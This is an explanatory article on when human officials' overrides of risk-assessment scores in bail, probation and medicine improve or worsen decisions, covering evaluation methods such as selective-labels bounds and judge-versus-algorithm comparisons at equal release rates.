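# When people overrule sound automated decisions: how fatigue, money, favouritism and other influences distort human overrides

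## What is a discretionary override, and what makes a determination evidence-supported?

Courts, probation services, hospitals and employers use scores, tests and fixed rules to help decide individual cases, and many allow staff to set the result aside, which is usually called an override. Some overrides correct an error because the person knows a relevant fact that the scoring system lacks. Others make the decision worse because the person is tired, has money at stake, is under pressure from a superior or wants to favour someone.

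The United States federal probation service provides a typical case. Its officers assess each person under supervision with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which has 15 items on criminal history, education and employment, substance abuse, social networks and attitudes to supervision. Total scores range from 0 to 18, where 5 or less means a low risk of a new offence and 13 or more means a high risk. Suppose a man scores 4. His officer reads the file, decides the score understates the danger and moves him to the high-risk level, and a supervising officer approves the change.

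Moves of this kind change how closely officers supervise people. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) covered 58,524 assessments. Officers averaged 3.1 contacts a month for people moved from low to high risk, against 1.1 for people who stayed at low. Police arrested 4.2 percent of the moved group within a year, close to the 4.0 percent among people who stayed at low and far below the 32 percent among people whose own scores had put them at high. The closer supervision may have prevented some arrests, so the comparison does not prove the moves mistaken. It is also weak evidence about officers' judgement, because a standing policy accounted for about nine in ten of the 1,272 moves, most of them under a rule for sex offenders.

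### Discretionary and policy overrides

A *determination* is the result that an automated system gives for one case, such as a risk class, a score band, a recommendation or a decision. The system can be as simple as a table of points, like the PCRA. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the field, found that most risk tools in criminal justice use older statistical methods of this sort and few use machine learning.

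In a *discretionary override*, a person uses their own judgement to replace a determination with a different result. In a *policy override*, a standing rule allows or requires the replacement for a whole class of cases. Federal probation policy lists four such classes: sex offenders, people with a pattern of persistent violence, people with signs of severe mental illness, and young people with extensive criminal histories. An officer who overrides for any other reason must write a full justification. An *upward* override makes the result stricter, and a *downward* override makes it more lenient.

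A policy override mostly reflects the views of whoever wrote the policy, while a discretionary override reflects what one person knew, believed and felt on a particular day. Official records don't always separate the two correctly. In the 2016 study, officers had filed 3,121 overrides as discretionary, but in 45 percent of these the policy already covered the written reason, so Cohen and colleagues moved them to the policy category. After that correction, discretionary overrides made up about a third of the total. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020), a later study of 259,571 people, found that discretionary overrides made up nearly half of the total and that overrides as a whole weakened the tool's predictions.

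### When evidence supports a determination

*Governed evidence* is evidence that an institution collects, checks and weighs under rules fixed before the case arose. The PCRA's items, points and cut-offs are the same for everyone, and the officer cannot change them because of a bad interview. A determination is *evidence-supported* if it rests on governed evidence, its inputs are correct, and the system has passed validation on cases of that kind.

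Even a good model can give wrong results when its inputs are wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) describe such a failure at the child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a statistical model gives each call a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, faulty database queries returned zeros for some of the facts about a family, so the hotline's staff sometimes saw the wrong score. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but when one was not, a worker who set it aside was not overriding an evidence-supported determination.

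Validation means checking a system's predictions against what later happened, preferably among people whose records weren't used to build it. In *Selecting a risk assessment tool to use in practice*, Fazel and Wolf (2018) report that more than 200 tools exist for assessing the risk of violence in criminal justice and psychiatry. They give ten questions to ask before choosing one, about how the tool was derived and how it performed in outside tests. It also matters who ran the tests. A 2013 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier studies) by Singh, Grann and Fazel found that tools' designers reported predictive validity about twice as high as independent researchers did, according to Palo Alto University's guide for forensic psychologists, *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*.

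The condition about scope is easy to overlook because a tool produces a number whether or not the case suits it. The PCRA is meant to guide supervision after conviction. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *An Overview of the Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment* (2018), the office had not fully examined the use of risk tools for other purposes, such as sentencing. A low PCRA class can therefore be evidence-supported when an officer uses it to plan home visits but not when a judge uses it to choose a prison term. The population matters too, because a score that corresponded to a 40 percent rate of violence in the group used to build a tool may correspond to another rate where treatment, supervision or levels of crime differ.

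A determination can meet all three conditions and still turn out badly in a single case, because it is an estimate of probability. Of the 17,881 people whom the PCRA classed as low risk and whom officers kept in that category, police arrested roughly 700 within a year. About two thirds of the people at high risk had no arrest. The *AUC* is a common measure of how well a tool separates cases with an outcome from cases without it. It is the chance that a random case with the outcome scores higher than a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For tools used at sentencing, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a range of 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people. At 0.70, a tool ranks such a pair in the wrong order about three times in ten.

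The calculations have two further limits. Someone has to choose the cut-off between "low" and "high", and that choice depends on how they weigh the harm of needless strictness against the harm of a missed danger. Most validation studies also count new arrests or convictions, which leave out many crimes and depend partly on where the police look.

### What the person adds

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi offer a simple model of how a person and a system come to differ. Let *Y* be the outcome to be predicted, such as a new arrest. The system works only from recorded facts, *X*, such as age, charges and past convictions. The person has *X* too, but also has *private information*, *U*, meaning relevant facts that the system lacks. The person's judgement is open to noise as well, written *ε*: cues with little or no bearing on the outcome, such as demeanour, or the person's own fatigue. The two predictions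 are then:

- system: *f*(*X*)
- person: *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*)

The letters *f* and *g* stand for the ways in which the system and the person turn information into a prediction.

An override helps when the private information improves the estimate more than the noise worsens it. Suppose the recorded facts about a man give a 20 percent risk of violence, but he has told his officer that he plans to attack a former partner, which raises the risk to 50 percent. The system's figure is then 30 points too low. If the officer, shaken by the conversation, puts the risk at 60 percent, that is 10 points too high, but the override still brings the estimate closer to the truth. Suppose a second man has the same score and no such plan, but is rude at the interview. His risk is still 20 percent, so an officer who puts it at 45 percent only adds 25 points of error.

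This condition applies to the cases a person chooses to override, not to their judgement in general. An officer who predicts worse than the tool across a whole caseload can still improve the results by overriding only the few cases where private information is decisive. Even a good judge of people does harm by overriding the wrong cases.

A fact is private information only if the system has not already counted it. In the 2016 probation study, officers cited substance abuse in 35 percent of discretionary overrides, although the PCRA has items on substance abuse. Unless the officer knew something that those items missed, the override counted the same fact twice. In the model, this double counting is a fault in *g*, the way the person weighs information, and it can occur without any noise.

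A study of bail decisions by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, offers some evidence on the balance between *U* and *ε*. The researchers trained a model to predict the judges' decisions rather than the defendants' behaviour. In simulation, following the model's predictions would have reduced crime more than the judges' own decisions did. The model used only recorded facts, so it left out both the judges' private information and their noise. Its better results suggest that, in those courts and on average, noise harmed the judges' decisions more than private information improved them.

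The model covers only prediction. A judge may accept a tool's estimate of risk and still choose a harsher sentence than it recommends, to deter crime or impose a just punishment.

### Four possible outcomes

A person who receives a determination can accept or override it, and the determination can be sound or wrong for the particular case. "Wrong" means that careful use of all the facts available at the time would have led to a different result.

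| | Determination sound | Determination wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person accepts** | Right acceptance | Wrong acceptance; *automation bias* if signs of the error were available |
| **Person overrides** | Wrong override; *algorithm aversion* is one cause | Right override |

*Algorithm aversion* is the rejection of a system's advice despite knowing it is more accurate than one's own judgement. De-Arteaga and colleagues trace it to seeing a system make mistakes, not understanding how it works and lacking control over it. In some experiments people knowingly gave up accuracy for a little influence over the result. Algorithm aversion does not explain every wrong override, since an official who takes a bribe to change a score may trust the score completely.

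*Automation bias* is the opposite tendency, to follow a system's output despite available signs that it is wrong. It can lead to errors of omission, in which a person fails to notice or act on a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a pilot relies on cockpit alerts and stops checking the instruments. It can also lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a false recommendation, such as by ordering an invasive test that the patient does not need. Accepting a wrong output is not automation bias if there was no available sign of the error.

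Researchers have mostly studied automation bias and algorithm aversion in different settings. Studies of automation bias concentrate on diagnosis in cockpits, clinics and control rooms, where a person could in principle check the facts at the time. Studies of algorithm aversion concentrate on forecasts of what people will do, where every method makes mistakes and each mistake gives people a reason for distrust. Most overrides in criminal justice concern forecasts.

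Real cases are often hard to assign to a cell of the table. A court that detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have offended if released. This is the *selective labels* problem, in which outcomes are visible only for some decisions.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

The question of whether a person can improve on a formula long predates current software. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which reviewed about 20 studies comparing clinical prediction, where a person combines the facts in their head, with statistical prediction, where a formula or table combines them. In every study, the statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians.

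Meehl also made the standard argument for exceptions. A formula may predict quite well whether someone will go to the cinema, but anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should disregard it, because it takes no account of so rare an event. A *broken-leg case* is one with a rare, decisive fact that the system leaves out. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl accepted the argument in a 1989 article but doubted that people would apply it sparingly. "When operating freely, clinicians apparently identify too many 'exceptions'," they wrote (quoted on CogSci Summaries, a website of notes on research papers). Few of the facts that prompt overrides are as easy to verify and as nearly decisive as a broken leg.

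A later meta-analysis of 136 studies by Grove and colleagues (2000) found statistical predictions about 10 percent more accurate on average, according to Palo Alto University. Another, of 67 studies, found an advantage of 13 percent overall and 17 percent for predicting violent or criminal behaviour.

The research on offending behind such conclusions had serious weaknesses. When Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined the existing systematic reviews in 2021, they found that none had directly compared risk tools with unstructured judgement. Two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89 percent had serious methodological flaws. Many used legal or administrative decisions as a proxy for estimates of risk, although such decisions can be made for other reasons. Viljoen and colleagues therefore conducted a preregistered meta-analysis of direct comparisons, published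 in 2025. Its results again favoured structured tools over unstructured judgement, as Palo Alto University reports, and it represents the current position in this field.

The structured tools in that result include some that leave room for judgement. In *structured professional judgement*, an assessor rates a set list of research-supported factors and then reaches an overall view without a formula. A 2008 survey of 113 studies found that these overall views predicted about as well as statistical scores, so human judgement can evidently be part of a prediction without making it less accurate. An override, however, comes after the structured work and replaces its result. In *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025), the pooled AUC for people whose risk level an assessor had changed was .674 before the override and .593 after it.

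In medicine the gap between people and formulas looks much smaller. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, a systematic review of 41 studies, reports a median AUC of 0.73 for statistical models of patients' prospects and 0.71 for clinicians, though 39 of the studies had a high risk of bias. One plausible reason is that a doctor at the bedside has more private information than a judge with a file. The advantage of statistical models in one field therefore can't be assumed to be the same in another.

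Nearly all of the research on clinical and statistical prediction compares a formula with a person working alone. Someone who overrides a formula has normally seen its result first, and may use it well or badly. This research is therefore *indirect evidence* about overrides, because the people studied were not overruling a determination. *Direct evidence* comes from studies of overrides themselves.

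### Three groups of distorting influence

An *extraneous factor* is anything that influences a decision but has no legitimate bearing on it. The model above combines these factors into a single noise term. That is too coarse for finding their causes, so it helps to sort them into three groups.

One group of influences concerns the decision-maker's state: fatigue, emotion, habit and convenience. These can affect a decision even when nobody gains from it. In a bail experiment by Dhami and Ayton (2001), a simple rule with only two factors best described the decisions of 75.5 percent of participants, although judges say they weigh many more. Such shortcuts can be surprisingly accurate, but they are a poor reason to overrule a system that already takes more factors into account.

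Incentives and pressure are another group of influences, such as pay that depends on the result, a manager's targets or the fear of blame. Fear of blame is likely to push overrides in one direction. A probation officer who lowers a risk level may have to answer for a later crime, while nobody can show that a person under needlessly close supervision would have behaved well without it. Upward overrides far outnumber downward ones in federal probation, which fits this account, but the policy on sex offenders explains much of the imbalance.

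The remaining group of influences is ties to the person judged and prejudice towards them, including friendship, family connection, shared background and hostility. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list experiments and studies of court records in which judges treated people from outside their own group differently, though this evidence is mostly indirect.

The groups can overlap, as when a tired officer falls back on a stereotype, but they tend to produce different patterns of error. Mood may make an officer too strict one day and too lenient the next, so some of the errors cancel out on average. A financial interest or a prejudice biases decisions in the same direction each time, so its effects accumulate across a caseload.

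A general preference for strictness or leniency is harder to classify. A strict judge may think it worse to release a dangerous person than to detain a harmless one, and a lenient judge may think the opposite. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi regard this as a choice between two kinds of error, not necessarily as bias. The preference becomes a distortion when the judge treats weak evidence as strong to reach the preferred result. They cite experiments and court data in which ideology had that effect.

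## How can anyone tell whether an override was a mistake?

A single outcome doesn't prove whether an override was a mistake. Suppose a bail judge releases a man whom a risk score had marked for detention, and police arrest him again within a month. The judge may still have had good reason to put the man's risk at 10 percent, and one in ten such releases will end in an arrest. If the man had stayed out of trouble, that wouldn't have proved the override right either.

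Strict overrides can't be checked even with this weak test, because a jailed defendant has no chance to offend or miss court. Anyone who judges overrides by their visible failures will therefore find mistakes only among the lenient ones.

The rate of overrides is no better a guide. Cohen and colleagues report that developers of risk tools advise keeping overrides to at most 10 percent of assessments, and perhaps to 2 or 3 percent, but that no research has yet established the best rate. Staff ought to override often if clerks often enter wrong data, and an official who overrides only 2 percent of cases may be wrong each time.

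### Strictness and ranking

A bail algorithm ranks defendants by risk, and a cut-off turns the ranking into recommendations to release or detain. A judge may accept the ranking but disagree with the cut-off, or may disagree with the ranking itself. Both disagreements produce overrides that look the same in the records.

Disagreement about the cut-off alone can produce many overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States, where an algorithm recommended release in about 84 percent of cases. The judges' release rates ranged from just over 70 percent to more than 95 percent. A judge who releases 70 percent of defendants must override the algorithm in at least 14 percent of cases, even if they agree entirely with how it ranks defendants by risk.

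Outcome data can show whether a ranking is good, but not whether a judge's cut-off is mistaken, because choosing a cut-off is a value judgement. A fair test of overrides therefore has to remove differences in strictness first.

### The same release rate for judge and algorithm

Angelova and colleagues do this by comparing each judge with an algorithm that is exactly as lenient as the judge. In their study a defendant "fails" by missing a court date or by being arrested for a new offence before the case ends. The measure takes four steps:

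1. Find the share of defendants whom the judge releases, and the share of those who fail. The second figure is *M*(judge).
2. Rank the defendants by the algorithm's score and move the cut-off until the algorithm would release the same share as the judge.
3. Estimate how many of the people below that cut-off would fail if the court released them all. This gives *M*(algorithm).
4. Subtract the second failure rate from the first.

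In symbols:

Δ*M* = *M*(judge) − *M*(algorithm at the judge's own release rate)

A positive Δ*M* means that the people the judge releases fail more often than the people the algorithm would have released, so the judge's overrides reduce accuracy, while a negative Δ*M* means the overrides improve it. A judge who is merely stricter or more lenient than the official cut-off gets a Δ*M* of zero, because the judge and the algorithm would pick the same people if they released at the same rate. Zero can also mean that good and bad overrides cancel out. Because Δ*M* is an average over a judge's whole caseload, it can't be used to tell which overrides were mistakes.

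In an invented example, a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80. Of those 80, 16 fail, so *M*(judge) is 20 percent. The algorithm's 80 lowest-risk defendants include 70 of the people the judge released.

| Judge's decision | Algorithm's choice at the same release rate | Defendants | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 70 | 12 |
| Release | Detain | 10 | 4 |
| Detain | Release | 10 | Unknown |
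| Detain | Detain | 10 | Unknown, but not needed |

The judge and the algorithm agree about 80 people, so the comparison is between the ten defendants only the judge released and the ten only the algorithm would have released. Four of the judge's ten failed. If fewer than four of the algorithm's ten would have failed, the algorithm made the better choice. But the judge detained all of those ten, so no one can observe how many would have failed.

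### The missing outcomes

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the selective labels problem as a student consultant to a small-loans company. When a loan officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right. When the officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record. An algorithm is therefore easy to check only when it is stricter than the human.

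Doctors face the same difficulty, which in medicine is called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that doctors order the definitive test only for some patients, often those they already suspect of having the disease. Estimates of a diagnostic method's accuracy can be wrong if they are based only on those patients.

One approach is to calculate the best and worst cases. If none of the ten cases that only the algorithm would have accepted had failed, its failure rate would be 12 out of 80, or 15 percent. If all ten had failed, it would be 22 out of 80, or 27.5 percent. Δ*M* is therefore between +5 points and −7.5 points. D'Amour shows that the width of such bounds depends on the share of cases that the human refused and the algorithm would have accepted. Here that share is ten cases in 100, which is enough that the judge could be either better or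 worse than the algorithm.

Bounds of this kind were nearly useless in the real study. Angelova and colleagues assumed first that no detained defendant would have failed, and then that all of them would have. Between those extremes, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

Leaving out the unknown ten gives a failure rate of 17.1 percent (12 of the other 70), but this assumes that the people the judge detained were no riskier than those the judge released. The judge may have detained them because a prosecutor described threats that appear nowhere in the score. They would then be more dangerous than their records suggest, and leaving them out would make the algorithm look better than it is. Matching each detained person to a released person with the same recorded facts has the same problem. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers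 with Selective Labels* (2026) therefore offers only bounds for cases where the judge has information the algorithm lacks. It gives exact estimates only under further assumptions, one of which is that the recorded facts account for who has a missing outcome.

### How random assignment helps

Courts often happen to assign cases in a way that helps researchers with this problem. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the bail court runs day and night, and judges cover it in rotation. Chance therefore largely determines which judge sees people arrested at about the same time and place. Different judges work days and nights, so the researchers compared judges within the same kind of shift. Those judges see roughly the same mix of defendants, which means researchers can learn something about the people one judge detained from the people another judge released.

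The ideal would be an extremely lenient judge. Suppose one of the judges in the invented court releases practically everyone in the algorithm's lowest-risk 80 percent. Chance has given this judge the same kind of defendants as everyone else, so the failure rate among those releases is a good estimate of what would happen if the algorithm decided. If it is 17.5 percent, then about 14 of the first judge's 80 low-scoring defendants would have failed. Twelve of those failures are already on record, which leaves two among the ten whom the judge detained. Four of the judge's own ten failed, so the overrides led to two extra failures among 80 releases:

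Δ*M* = 20 − 17.5 = +2.5 points

Few courts have a judge who releases everyone in the low-scoring group, so the researchers estimate the failure rate for such a judge by extending the trend across actual judges, a method from *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022). Suppose judges who release 80 percent of the group see 16.5 percent of the people they release fail, and judges who release 90 percent see 17 percent fail. A straight line through those two points reaches 17.5 percent at a release rate of 100 percent. In the real data, a straight line gave an estimated failure rate of 13.8 percent for everyone the algorithm recommended for release, and a more flexible curve gave 12.8 percent.

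The method is weakest where the line extends beyond the most lenient judge. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that if all the experts agree about certain people, those people never appear in the data. For example, if no judge would release a defendant, comparing judges cannot reveal how he would have behaved. In the bail study, this stretch was short at the lower risk scores, where at least one judge usually released everybody. The researchers also tried other curves, and a version that used the line only as far as the most lenient judge and bounds after that. The estimated share of judges who did worse than the algorithm stayed between 87 and 98 percent, so that result does not depend on the exact shape of the line.

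An older study, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), used random assignment to compare judges' decisions with those a computer model would have made. It is the working-paper version of the bail research discussed earlier, and it also separated strictness from accuracy. In its simulation, the model could cut crime by up to 24.8 percent with no change in the jailing rate, or cut the jail population by 42 percent with no increase in crime. The judges had never seen the model's predictions, so the result cannot show how well they would have chosen when to overrule it.

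### Randomising who sees the score

Researchers can also create the random variation themselves. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports interim results of a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges at bail hearings choose between cash bail and release on a signature, without a deposit. The trial used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score based on age and nine facts about criminal history. A formula turns the score into a recommendation, which judges saw at randomly selected hearings. Defendants did not know whether the judge had seen it.

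The design uses algebra to avoid part of the selective labels problem. Imagine 100 hearings without the score and 100 with it. Because the split is random, about the same number of defendants in each group, *K*, would fail if the judge released them on a signature. Nobody knows *K*. Suppose that without the score, the judge sets bail for 25 people, and 12 of the other 75 fail. The remaining *K* − 12 potential failures must be among the 25, so the judge set bail needlessly for 25 − (*K* − 12) = 37 − *K* people. Suppose that with the score, the judge sets bail for 30 people, and 10 of the other 70 fail. The judge then set bail needlessly for 30 − (*K* − 10) = 40 − *K* people. In this example, showing the score led to two fewer failures and three more needless bail orders, whatever the value of *K*.

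In Dane County, judges agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it, but their rate of wrong decisions did not change. The trial had no group in which the PSA decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only put bounds on how its errors would compare with the judges'. The bounds were narrow enough to show that, for missed court dates and new violent crime, always following the PSA would have produced more errors than the judges made, whether or not they saw the score. Much of the difference came from the PSA recommending bail for people who would have behaved well without it.

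This does not necessarily contradict Angelova and colleagues' finding that about 90 percent of judges did worse than their algorithm, because the two studies measured different things. The PSA formula recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of the Dane County hearings, and the judges imposed it in about 25 percent. Ben-Michael and colleagues did not adjust for that gap. When most defendants would behave well anyway, a stricter rule tends to make more errors even if it ranks defendants by risk as well as the judge does. The trial is good evidence against following those recommendations automatically, but weaker evidence on whether the judges were better at telling risky defendants from safe ones.

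A newer analysis, *Triage Score* (2026), also uses a trial of the PSA with randomly assigned recommendations, and its data include all the information judges had when they decided. This makes it more reasonable to estimate a missing outcome from similar cases, because the judge is less likely to have acted on something the researchers cannot see.

### Accuracy before and after an override

Most research on probation uses a simpler method. For people whose risk level an officer has changed, the researcher calculates the AUC twice, once with the original levels and once with the new ones. If the second figure is lower, the changes made the ranking worse. Cohen and colleagues found that the AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.63 for discretionary overrides in federal probation.

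The method has the advantage of needing no random assignment. General strictness does not distort its results, since moving everyone up one level would leave the order of the cases the same. People on probation also live in the community whatever their level, so new arrests can come to light for all of them.

Records don't show how someone would have behaved at their original supervision level. Suppose an officer moves 100 low-scoring people up to close supervision because 30 of them would otherwise be arrested, and the supervision prevents 20 of those arrests. The records then show ten arrests, about as many as a low score would predict. The officer was right and acted effectively, yet the AUC falls. Closer supervision can also bias the result in the other direction by revealing offences that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

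Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall arrest rate of people with overrides was 15 percent under both the original and the adjusted levels. This does not answer the objection, because both figures count the same arrests of the same people, only sorted into different groups. The two rates had to be equal however well the supervision worked.

In another, more useful comparison, they matched people who had discretionary overrides with people who had none but were similar in score, age, sex, race and district, and held the final supervision level constant. The people with overrides had about half the odds of arrest. If supervision at a given level is much the same for everyone, prevention can't easily explain so large a gap. The comparison suggests that officers moved many people to the wrong level. But those people may still have been somewhat riskier than their original scores implied,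 in which case a smaller move might have been right.

### Frequent and rare overriders

Some studies compare people who override often with people who seldom do. If the extra overrides draw on useful knowledge, the frequent overriders should get better results. Hoffman, Kahn and Li used this approach in a 2018 study of hiring. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary, the study found that managers who overrode often ended up with worse hires.

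The less similar the two groups' cases are, the less reliable the comparison is. A manager in a town with few applicants may override often because the test has recommended nobody who will take the job, and may get weaker staff for the same reason. Strictness matters here too, since an official who dislikes the cut-off will override often without disagreeing about anyone's rank. In the bail study, where cases were assigned almost at random, Angelova and colleagues found no significant link between how often judges overrode the algorithm and how well they did.

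"Frequent overrider" may also not describe a stable type of person. According to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), most studies treat a judge's readiness to follow an algorithm as a fixed trait. If it changes with experience or working conditions, a difference between two groups of judges may reflect when and where they worked rather than how good their judgement is. Trials like the one in Dane County have a related weakness. A judge who sees the score at some hearings may learn from it and decide differently at the others, so the two groups of hearings are no longer separate. Randomising by judge instead of by case would avoid this, but few researchers have done so in studies of people working with algorithms.

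### Goals that the score leaves out

All these methods count an override as a mistake if it makes predictions worse, but the official may have had aims other than accurate prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues name this as one of the two main obstacles to comparing judges with algorithms, alongside the missing outcomes. A judge might care about racial inequality, or care far more about violence than about missed court dates. If so, a positive Δ*M* could result from a legitimate choice.

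Bail decisions are a good place to test overrides because the law leaves judges little room to pursue goals of their own. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges may consider a fact about a defendant only if it bears on the risk of a missed court date or a new arrest. They may not detain someone as a punishment or for refusing to admit guilt. If a judge pursues another goal and more defendants miss court or are rearrested as a result, the judge has done worse at the task the law sets, even though the cause may not be poor prediction.

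Angelova and colleagues also checked whether other goals could explain their results. Judges with poor results generally did worse than the algorithm on racial fairness too, which suggests they weren't giving up accuracy for fairness. Among defendants with the same likelihood of failing, their decisions produced a wider gap between the release rates of white and non-white people. These judges also tended to do badly within groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness of charge. They should have matched the algorithm within each group if they simply preferred to release certain kinds of people, such as those with minor charges. The pattern held when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new arrests. It was weaker for violent offences, which occurred in about 2 percent of cases.

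These checks make the objection much less plausible for bail, though they cover only the goals the researchers could measure. They would not detect a judge who tends to release parents of young children. It can also be unclear whether the judge meant to detain the defendant. Judges in the city set money bail in about 47 percent of cases, and the study counts a defendant who did not pay as detained. If the judge chose an amount that the defendant seemed able to afford, the error was about his finances rather than his risk.

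Mistaken overrides are much harder to identify in sentencing, because the law permits several aims at once. Suppose a charity's treasurer has stolen from it for years and has a very low risk score. A judge may send him to prison to punish him or to deter others, and if he never offends again, that does not show that the sentence was wrong. A risk tool usually covers only some of these aims. Angelova and colleagues see a similar problem in college admissions.

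Probation falls between the two. In about 9 percent of the discretionary overrides for which Cohen and colleagues could code the reasons, officers mentioned electronic or other location monitoring, which creates extra work whether or not the person is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues doubt that workload is a proper reason to change someone's risk level. But an officer who raises the level to make time for monitoring isn't predicting an arrest, so the lack of one doesn't show that the officer forecast badly.

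## What happens when judges and probation officers override risk scores?

Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied often overrode their algorithm, and on average the overrides made the results worse. The study covers 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Defendants stayed in jail in 12 percent of the cases where the algorithm recommended release, and got out in 54 percent of the cases where it recommended detention. The overall override rate was 18 percent. Strict and lenient overrides were about equally common, because the algorithm recommended release far more often than detention. Researchers have also found frequent overrides in Kentucky and Virginia.

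### Bail judges in one city

The judges usually decide before the hearing, from a written report. The report gives two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of a missed court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. A new-arrest score of 6 produces a recommendation to detain. The report also contains facts that the algorithm doesn't use, such as the defendant's race, address and telephone number, the details of the charge, and any warning from the pretrial services officer who prepared the case. The hearing is held by video link and generally lasts less than five minutes, almost always without a prosecutor. Most of the information that only the judges use is therefore on paper, where researchers can see it too.

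The judges paid attention to the algorithm. Their release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where its recommendation changes from release to detention. But when they overrode it, they mostly chose badly. The failure rate (missed court dates or new arrests) among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent, higher than if the algorithm had chosen whom to release at the same rate. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. The published article (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2025) gives the same two percentages in its abstract, and the more detailed figures come from working papers of 2022 and 2023. The researchers estimate that following the algorithm at the judges' own release rates would have prevented about 300 failures a year.

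The researchers claim that 69 percent of the judges did worse than they would have done by choosing at random. They estimate that 14.7 percent of all defendants would fail if released, so a random selection would fail at about that rate. Of the people the judges released, 15.9 percent failed. If both figures are right, the roughly 17 percent of defendants who were kept in jail were less likely to fail than those released, with a failure rate of only about 9 percent had they been let out.

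That claim is much less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. The 14.7 percent estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, and because the detained group is small, an error of that size would move the 9 percent figure by about six points. The share of judges who did worse than chance ranged from 41 to 92 percent under other reasonable ways of estimating the missing outcomes.

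It fell to 8 percent in a check that Angelova and colleagues reported in 2022, which counted defendants as released only if the judge had not set money bail. This excludes judges' mistakes about what a defendant can afford. Nearly all the judges still did worse than the algorithm, so the main result doesn't depend on money bail, but the comparison with random choice largely does.

### What the better judges did differently

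The researchers labelled a judge "low-skill" if there was at least a 90 percent probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm. They labelled all the others "high-skill", including some whose results were unclear. Compared with the algorithm, low-skill judges raised the failure rate by 3.5 points and high-skill judges lowered it by 1.5 points. These differences were not just luck, because a judge's performance in the earlier half of their cases predicted their performance in the later half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for statistical noise.

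High-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm at the same points on the risk scale and gave similar weight to the recorded facts. To find out why their results differed, the researchers trained a model for each group to predict its decisions from the recorded facts alone, then estimated what would have happened if the model had decided. The two models performed almost identically, and a little worse than the algorithm. The high-skill judges did better than the model of their decisions, while the low-skill judges did worse than theirs.

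The models reproduce the judges' habits but leave out whatever else influenced them in a particular case. Those other influences helped in one group and did harm in the other. In the 2022 version of the paper, habits the model could predict accounted for only 0.4 points of the 2.4-point average loss. Most of the loss therefore came from how judges used other information, or from noise, not from consistently misreading criminal records.

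The written reports suggest where low-skill judges went wrong. They were less willing than high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact strongly predicts failure. They were more willing to release people accused of violence against an adult and people whose file contained a warning from the pretrial services officer, although both facts do predict failure.

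The researchers also asked 28 of the judges to rate the importance of 19 factors in decisions about money bail, and the answers were consistent with this. High-skill judges were 19 percentage points less likely to give much weight to demographic factors, mainly race, and 16 percentage points more likely to give weight to factors such as mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances. With so few judges, both differences are only about twice their standard errors.

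The judges' performance had no clear connection with most facts about their backgrounds, including experience, sex, race, party and whether they had a law degree. The exception was that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

Judges in the two groups also used different conditions of release. For defendants with the same score, low-skill judges set money bail about 10 percentage points more often. High-skill judges were 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision before trial and 9 percentage points more likely to impose conditions about drugs or alcohol, such as treatment.

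This makes "skill" harder to interpret. The method treats each defendant as someone who would or would not fail if released, whatever conditions the judge attached. But if treatment or supervision prevents a failure, the judge who ordered it will appear to have predicted well. The judge has still done a good job, but the result doesn't show that they can tell risky defendants from safe ones better than the algorithm can.

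### After an unrelated violent arrest

Part of the study shows that an extraneous factor influences actual overrides. Occasionally a judge hears the case of someone arrested for a homicide, rape or other serious violent crime while on release awaiting trial. Such crimes are rare, and usually a different judge had released the person, so the judge hearing the new case learns almost nothing from it about the next defendant.

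Judges nevertheless became stricter. Over the next four shifts, their release rate in unrelated cases was 5.4 percentage points lower on average, though it had returned to normal by the fourth. They also overrode release recommendations more often, by 5.2 points. The low-skill judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points, while the high-skill judges' rate hardly changed. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary for general readers, plots the low-skill judges' release rate by shift and shows a maximum drop of about 12 points. The 5.8-point difference between the groups is only suggestive, because it is less than twice its likely standard error.

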